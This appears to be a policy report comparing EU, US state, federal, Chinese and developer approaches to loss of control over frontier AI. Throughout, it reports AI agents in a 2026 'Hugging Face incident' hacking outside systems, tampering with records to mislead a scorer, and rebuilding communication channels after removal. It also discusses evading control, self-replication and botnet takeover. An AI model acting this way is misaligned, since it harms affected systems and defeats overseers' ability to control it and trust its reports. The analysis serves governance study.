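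Kaminski and Selbst point out that this design suits AI that one company develops and another uses for a particular purpose. A frontier model has no particular purpose, since the same weights can rank job applicants, write a poem or break into a network. Every chatbot would be high-risk if officials classified models by their most dangerous use, but hardly any would be if they went by the developer's stated purpose.

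The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT made it obvious that general-purpose models did not fit the Act's risk tiers. Legislators then wrote a separate chapter for these models instead of adapting the tiers.

### Sorting models by computation

The new chapter classifies models by capability rather than purpose, using training computation as a rough proxy. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market.

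Engineers usually estimate training computation by multiplying the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion fragments, takes about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments, it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and be over it, although the two models might be almost equally capable. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. A developer can't escape the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none.

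A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Developers book their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate before the main training run whether the model will cross it. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it exists, much earlier than inspectors learn of ordinary products such as toys.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of weaker models are exempt from some paperwork if they release them as free and open source, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

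### What a signatory promises

The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta declined. A developer that does not sign has to convince the Commission that it complies in some other way.

Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists deception, self-replication and the autonomous creation of other AI models among the possible causes of loss of control.

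For loss of control, a signatory first defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. One tier might begin when a model can break out of an isolated machine without help. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, and the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The signatory then writes scenarios, runs tests, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the model gets around a safeguard.

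Under the Code, the signatory may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. This rule is much closer to the loss-of-control framing than to ordinary product law, since it can require a developer to stop training a model or stop using one internally. But the signatory itself defines the risk tiers and decides what is acceptable. It explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith.

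Some of the Code's remedies still come from product law. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may have to "withdraw, or recall the model", which is impossible once the weights are public.

Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. A model copying its own weights out of secure storage counts as a cybersecurity breach. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which limits how much the deadlines can help. OpenAI, a signatory, found on 19–20 July 2026 that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, so if OpenAI sold it in Europe, a report would have been due by about 25 July,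 more than a week after the intrusion ended.

### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) separates two easily confused questions: what a developer must do before releasing a model that the Act covers, and whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company.

The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main pre-training run, and that developers must manage systemic risk from then on. The Code asks for light tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release. However, Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. One way to reconcile these rules is to read them as requiring a developer that releases a model to have managed its risks from the start, while a developer that abandons the model may have no duty beyond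 notifying the Commission. That would be awkward, because the danger during training is the same in both cases.

The AI Act applies to AI *systems* once a company places them on the market or puts them into service, including for its own use, but it applies to general-purpose *models* only once a company places them on the market. Read literally, the Act leaves out a model that only the developer's staff use.

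Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that staff rarely use a model on its own, but rather a system that combines it with tools and permissions. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, if a developer's Paris office used an unreleased coding agent, the Act would cover the model inside it. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely apply to weak systems that companies use internally but not to the most capable models.

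The same recital also supports the opposite conclusion. It exempts a model that a developer uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". A court could read this as cancelling the exemption for these models, or as a reminder that they have extra duties once they are on the market. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that maintains a developer's commercial chatbot might meet that condition, but an experimental model that a few researchers use probably would not.

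Article 2(6) also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. If this included research on AI itself, a developer could use a frontier model to design its successor without any duties under the Act. Pistillo argues for a narrower reading, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law. That law distinguishes scientific research, which takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at developing products. On this reading, a small model that researchers train to misbehave in a laboratory experiment would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's next product would not.

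The analogy is reasonable, but a court might prefer one with the EU's data protection law, which, as Pistillo acknowledges, interprets scientific research broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. AI also has no obvious equivalent of a tonne.

The table applies Pistillo's reading, together with the Commission's guidelines, to five cases.

| Case | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
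| Frontier model in training, intended for sale in Europe | Developer must notify the Commission and, in the Commission's view, already manage systemic risk |
| Unreleased frontier model inside a coding agent that staff in Paris use | Probably covered |
| The same agent, used only in California | Unclear; may depend on whether anyone uses its output in the EU |
| Small model trained to misbehave for a laboratory experiment | Exempt as scientific research |
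| Finished model that nobody uses yet | Probably outside the Act until someone uses or releases it |

It is unclear whether European law covers the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The model ran as agents with tools, so it was part of a system, but only a few of OpenAI's staff used it. If they were all in the United States, it is doubtful that OpenAI had put it into service in the Union. But the Commission treats everything a developer makes from the same main pre-training run as a single model. If the research model came from the same run as a model on sale in Europe, it would be covered as a version of that model, however few people used it.

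Even where the Act does apply, the AI Office may learn little. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also consider the research exception narrow, but note that the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. For internal systems, the main document is a general description of how the developer manages risk. Internal systems also change continuously, and the developer decides which changes are important enough to require a new assessment. Kwon and Casper blame these gaps on assumptions inherited from product regulation, in particular that development ends before deployment begins and that the risks come from outside users, both of which the 2026 break-ins contradicted.

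### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* explains. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, and four months is too short for the Court to have ruled on a dispute about internal deployment.

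Legislators also amended the Act in 2026. After the Commission complained that the technical standards were not ready, they postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Those for uses such as ranking job applicants now start in December 2027. Docker's *What Does EU AI Act Compliance Require?* lists two changes that took effect on 2 December 2026: a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and the end of a grace period for adding machine-readable labels to AI output. The late addition is therefore enforceable, while much of the original product-safety design does not yet apply.

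### Objections to the hybrid

*The EU AI Act* (Almada and Petit, 2022) called the draft law a "legal medley" of product safety and fundamental rights. It identified three problems: technology changes faster than law, the means do not match the ends, and institutions keep doing what they were built to do. ChatGPT's arrival during the negotiations is an example of the first problem.

The mismatch between means and ends is clearest for rights. An engineer can measure a car's stopping distance, but no test can establish how many applicants a company should be allowed to reject unfairly. Kaminski and Selbst similarly argue that measuring and reducing risk works better for physical injuries than for rights, and that it treats some remaining harm to rights as acceptable. Loss of control is more like a physical hazard in this respect, because nobody disputes that it would be bad, but nobody yet has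 a good way to measure it.

Kaminski and Selbst also object that the Act treats AI systems as products rather than bureaucratic processes. Whether hiring software is fair, for example, depends partly on how managers use it, which inspecting the software would not reveal. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer technical standards, drafted by private bodies, on the inside. People whose rights an AI system violates cannot sue under the Act and must rely on other laws, such as data protection law or, for some injuries, the Product Liability Directive.

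The objection about processes applies strongly to frontier developers, because safety engineers found that the most serious gaps may be in who monitors an agent and who can stop it. The Code addresses this better than the rest of the Act does. In it, Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. They recommend having an executive who monitors the risk and does not also run research or product development.

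Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticises the concept of systemic risk. Carey argues that officials use it because they do not know what the most capable models will do, and that the label does not help them find out. The definition is also circular, because a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, whatever those can do. About 25 models had passed the computation threshold by 2025, but this did not show that they were dangerous or that the others were safe. A developer can also make a model more capable without adding to its training computation, by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

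Carey compares a threshold based on today's understanding of AI to an EU rule on the mesh size of fishing nets. The rule was meant to protect small fish, but scientists later questioned it because catching the large fish left a poorer breeding stock. The AI threshold could go wrong in the same way. Carey also objects that developers largely define the risks they must manage, and that the strictest duties apply to models although the harm comes from systems built with them.

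Some of this criticism is out of date because Carey was writing about drafts of the Code. The final version names four risks, including loss of control, so developers cannot use their own definitions to exclude it. Signatories must also consider the software and computing power that a model will be used with. But they still set their own risk tiers, and a vague threshold is a bigger problem for loss of control than for most hazards because there may be no chance to correct it after the first disaster.

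### Adapting what exists

Defenders of the hybrid can answer that Europe does not need to start again. Almada and Petit themselves proposed adjusting the Act rather than replacing it. The EU has only the powers its treaties give it. These include broad power over the internal market, while member states keep responsibility for internal security. Writing the Act as a market law allowed the EU to regulate AI under its existing treaties. The Commission already has an AI Office, so supervising frontier models does not require a new agency.

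The Commission can also change the computation threshold, or add other measures of capability, without a new law. It can revise its guidelines on internal use even more easily. This flexibility is valuable when nobody knows which capabilities will matter, but it adds to the uncertainty that Carey complains about.

The Commission may not use these powers to change essential elements of the Act, and extending the Act to every internally deployed model would probably change one. Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act, as they did in 2026, although those amendments mostly gave companies more time. The new amendment could be short, because the Act already covers systems that a developer puts into service for its own use in the Union, and legislators could apply the same words to models. They would still have to decide how to treat a model that a developer trains and uses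 entirely in California and never offers to anyone in Europe.

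## How governments outside the EU frame it

California has authority over a frontier model that never leaves a Californian laboratory, though the EU may not. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

### California's SB 53

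SB 53 applies to developers rather than products. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 40 trillion word fragments, would be just over California's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

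The Act is about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
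- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The third item brings the loss-of-control framing into the Act, but evading control does not by itself count as a catastrophe. An agent that copied itself to servers nobody could find and then did nothing would not have caused one. The developer would still have to consider in advance whether such an agent could go on to do enormous damage.

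A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law covers internal use much more clearly than the EU AI Act, where coverage depends on how a court reads a recital.

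The rules on incidents are weaker. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Stolen or altered model weights and "loss of control", which the Act does not define, count only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above 50 people or $1 billion. An incident can also be a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

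It is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under these rules. It injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Some agents tampered with records, apparently to mislead an automated scorer. The exception for tests might not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, but the state would still have to show that misleading a scorer amounts to subverting a developer's controls. Because the reporting rule depends mostly on casualties, it can miss a loss of control that has not yet hurt anybody.

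A large developer that breaks the Act, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum penalty would be 3%, or $15 million. The Act gives no official the power to stop a company from training, using or releasing a model.

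Legislators had considered a stricter version, but to meet objections they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The advocacy group ARI complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act protects whistleblowers only if they are employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on older laws.

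The subject of SB 53 comes largely from the loss-of-control framing, but the law works more like the rules that require listed companies to publish their accounts. Developers decide what is safe enough, and the state can punish them for misleading the public or failing to do what they said they would.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of California's definitions, including the one about evading control, so their incident-reporting rules have the same gap. The table compares the three laws as they stand in December 2026.

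| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Filing needed to develop or operate a model in the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
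| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York law changed considerably after legislators first passed it in 2025. The original version would have barred large developers from releasing a model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest any of the three states came to an ordinary product-safety rule. It also required independent audits, which were dropped after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

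The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This differs from a licence in that the statement mainly gives the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the office that receives it has no express power to refuse it because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

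Because of the filing, officials will know who is developing frontier models in New York, whether or not the developers release anything. The law creates a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, and makes the developers pay for it. The office can write further rules, for example on what a company must disclose after an incident. Developers need its approval to report on internal use on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas California lets them choose the schedule.

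Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. NYU Stern reports that the technology industry fiercely opposed it, except for Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given the power to enforce them. This could expose gaps like the one safety engineers found in developers' public documents, which made nobody clearly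 responsible for pausing a model. But the auditor checks whether the developer follows the law and its own framework, so a developer that follows a weak framework still passes.

The three state laws allow for future federal regulation. Officials in each state can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reports, and Illinois requires those rules to include independent audits.

### California's shutdown inquiry

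On 18 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials and outside experts to study further measures. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that these included an emergency shutoff for frontier models, independent monitors inside laboratories, and a longer list of incidents that companies must report. The order did not require anyone to build a shutoff, but it sped up two new laws on independent assessment. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets standards for auditors.

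Newsom had rejected this idea in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. His panel of four included Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University, and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). The blogger decadeseven adds that the experts were to recommend how to verify a shutdown mechanism and how to deal with loss-of-control incidents.

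A duty to be able to shut a model down would address loss of control more directly than anything in SB 53, but compliance would be hard to verify. A regulator would need to know whether a developer can notice a problem and stop every copy of a model before it does serious harm. A planned demonstration would show only part of this. An unannounced drill would also test the judgement of staff, who saw no need to stop the hacking test at OpenAI in June.

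Even a reliable shutoff would not work on open-weight models or stolen copies. It would also have to cover unreleased models, because an unreleased research model did most of the damage in July.

Newsom presented the panel's recommendations in November (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). They would bind developers only if California turned them into legislation.

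### The White House Accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers companies that train and release frontier models, and Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, both in training and after deployment, with attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats.
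2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator outside the company makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the other layers.

In the first layer, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". This wording fits the summer's incidents well because it applies whether or not a model is on sale or anybody was hurt, and whether the cause was a misaligned agent or a badly configured machine. OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins would all have counted as failures under it, though SB 53 might not have required a report on any of them. But "unintended" does not cover a company deliberately giving an agent too much access. All four layers are about monitoring, checking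 and repairing, and none specifically calls for proof that a company can shut a model down.

The accord therefore covers much the same subject as the loss-of-control framing. Its enforcement is weaker than under either framing, because it creates no legal duty and has no penalties. Business Standard points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, leaving the companies to meet and develop standards themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text allows that the measures might one day become law.

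Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second layer is meant to prevent this, but an internal team can do so only if executives listen to it. The outside auditor and the board committee are therefore more promising, provided companies choose people willing to embarrass them.

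### Bills in Congress

Also on 29 September, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose definition of loss of control is broad, had already proposed mandatory testing in 2025 in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The 2025 bill lists loss of control among the dangers to test for, but its main prohibition applies at release, so a company that used a dangerous model only internally would not breach it.

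In late 2026, the debate over the main AI safety bill before Congress is largely about who may evaluate a model and who may block it. Safety advocates consider the bill stronger than a draft from Anthropic, which would require no licence for evaluators and would make the government prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Both proposals would go well beyond the accord, which gives the government no power to block anything.

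The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, clearly treats AI as a product-safety issue. As decadeseven explains, it would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems, on grounds such as defective design or inadequate warnings. They could seek damages only after harm had occurred. A federal claim would mean that plaintiffs no longer had to rely on state courts, which disagree over whether software is a product, but it would not make developers any better able to pay for a catastrophe.

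### Consumer-protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The law does not mention AI, and whether it applies depends on how a company treats consumers. In 2024, for example, the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as a robot lawyer, of never having tested whether the software performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. In 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. Both were product-safety actions concerning products that people were already using.

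The same law could make the White House accord partly enforceable. The FTC has long treated broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deception. If a company told its customers that an independent auditor checked its models and no auditor did, the FTC could bring a case. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and an administration that has told developers to police themselves may not want the FTC to bring such cases.

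On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

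Like Florida's motion against OpenAI, the suit uses a law about commerce to seek an order about research. This appeals to the plaintiffs because a court can issue an injunction without waiting for Congress. But a private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that staff time spent countering a practice could count as such a loss. The nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge that developing a dangerous technology is an unfair business practice even if consumers have not yet bought it.

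### From safety to security

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and renamed them in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Its new mandate emphasised cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and the risks of foreign AI systems, as well as helping American companies compete.

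The new names reflect a security framing, in which advanced AI is mainly a capability that hostile states, criminals or terrorists might use or steal. Governments that take this view tend to protect model weights, restrict who can use a model, and test what it would let an attacker do. In one respect this framing fits frontier AI better than ordinary product law does, because it lets governments act before a model is released, when a spy could already steal it from the laboratory.

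The security framing differs from the loss-of-control framing in who the opponent is. A government worried about security wants powerful models in the right hands, but guarding a model from thieves solves only part of the problem if nobody can reliably direct it. The security framing can also be an argument for speed. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he wants to keep ahead of China, and Business Standard quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". But a country gains no security from being the first to build a system it cannot control.

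In practice, work on security and work on loss of control overlap. The British institute has continued to study whether people can control AI agents, and it reported Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in August. Much of what defenders know about intruders already inside a system also applies to an agent looking for a way out of a test environment. The change of name therefore did less damage to loss-of-control research than to work on discrimination. But both institutes began by testing models under voluntary agreements, with no legal power to block a release or stop a training run.

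Britain's Labour Party proposed binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and its new government repeated the commitment in the King's Speech that July. Ministers then postponed the bill, partly to consider a broader one. As first described, the rules would have applied to developers because of what they were building, much like the American state laws, so they were closer to the loss-of-control framing than to product regulation. The government did not settle which event would trigger the rules or what the penalty for a breach would be, and the framing has little effect until legislators decide those details.

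### China

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework addresses loss of control more bluntly than American law does. The first version, published by a national standards committee in 2024, warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. A revised version in 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles and recommended ways for people to intervene in an emergency. The framework guides companies and officials but is not a law, so breaching it carries no penalty of its own.

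China's binding rules instead focus on generative AI offered to the public. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies providing such services are responsible for their content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can order a provider to correct violations or suspend its service. The measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. In this they resemble ordinary product law, though their purpose is as much political control as consumer safety. A Chinese developer's unreleased agent could therefore pose a risk that the framework describes without falling under the measures.

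The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives a more recent view from a Chinese-led group with many foreign members. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme, and experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed. The report does not represent any country's position. It describes crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing problems today. It places loss of control among catastrophic and existential risks, whose triggers are still poorly understood. For harm that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take over a system, reduce its functions, roll it back or shut it down.

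These recommendations combine a product regulator's timing with safeguards against loss of control. The report also assessed how prepared 24 countries were, using public information up to August 2026. Most did better on institutions than on technical safety or checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do, or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The survey can miss arrangements that governments keep secret, but it suggests that many countries have set up bodies to oversee AI before giving them reliable ways to learn that something has gone wrong.

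### The Paris Call and the UN

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The call's title names both safety and security, and its promises would suit any of the framings. Outside testing is common in product regulation, and a shared alert could help other developers contain an agent that had already escaped. But the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so an alert system limited to the signatories would leave out much of the industry.

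Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reports that two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Countries could build the framework around loss of control, which the UN's scientific panel has already defined, or around weapons, crime or consumer harm, which they may agree on more easily. Guterres cannot require them to do either. Even if they met the November 2027 deadline, most would have to pass national laws before anyone could enforce the framework against a developer.

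## How developers frame the problem

Developers have also changed how they describe the danger. The clearest record of this is three essays that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published between June and November 2026.

### From disclosure to the aviation model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have regulated the wrong things. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could leave staff spending 95% of their compliance effort on ones that hardly mattered. It therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025.

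By June 2026, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test each large model in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three risks. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.

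Anthropic's companion page, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would limit the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development spending.

This proposal treats loss of control as a defect that inspectors can look for before release. It would also have required OpenAI to secure its whole development environment, which might have helped prevent the Hugging Face incident a month later. But it would have let the government intervene only in deployment. Anthropic admitted that its plans for coping with loss of control were less developed than those for other dangers. It could recommend early-warning systems and stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics, but for AI systems outside their developers' control it could only suggest directions for further work, such as infrastructure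 for shutting them down.

### What would make AI more like nuclear material

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", threatening humanity and not just public safety. Much stricter rules might then be necessary. Aviation and nuclear rules differ partly in when they apply, since regulators certify an aircraft design before passengers board, while governments control who may possess weapons-grade uranium even if nobody plans to sell it.

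Amodei does not say what evidence would move a system from one class to the other. He comes closest in a footnote, where he explains that severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse. That suggests two criteria, but both come from an example about misuse. He offers no equivalent for loss of control, although it is one of his four areas for testing.

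In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast suggests what to measure, though it does not set a threshold.

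The footnote's first criterion can be applied to loss of control by treating the agent as the attacker. The test is then whether defenders who know about an agent can remove it faster than it spreads. Security teams could practise removing agents from a sealed copy of a company's network, and investigators could record how long removal took in real incidents. By this measure, the July agents still belonged in the airplane class, because Hugging Face cut them off before it knew whose they were. The agents showed some ability to recover, since they built a new message board after OpenAI's repairs wiped the one they had improvised, but OpenAI could still end the runs. An agent that kept coming back after competent defenders had tried everything would be strong evidence for the nuclear class.

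OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. Systems with High capability need adequate safeguards before deployment, and those with Critical capability also need them during development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. It applied its strictest controls to the model's training and testing, and introduced GPT-6 Astra the following month. The Critical threshold therefore affected how OpenAI developed the model, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided whether a model had reached it, and could change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging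 Face* (2026) reported that month that OpenAI was rewriting the rules. The 2025 version also had a gap on loss of control, because it tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities but left autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as topics for research.

### Slowing the frontier

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing, or deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. The first was the Hugging Face incident, and the second was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because developers increasingly used it to build the next generation of AI. If this recursive self-improvement continued unchecked, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

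He had seen little sense in a pause when campaigners proposed one in 2023. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about misaligned agents, so it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models.
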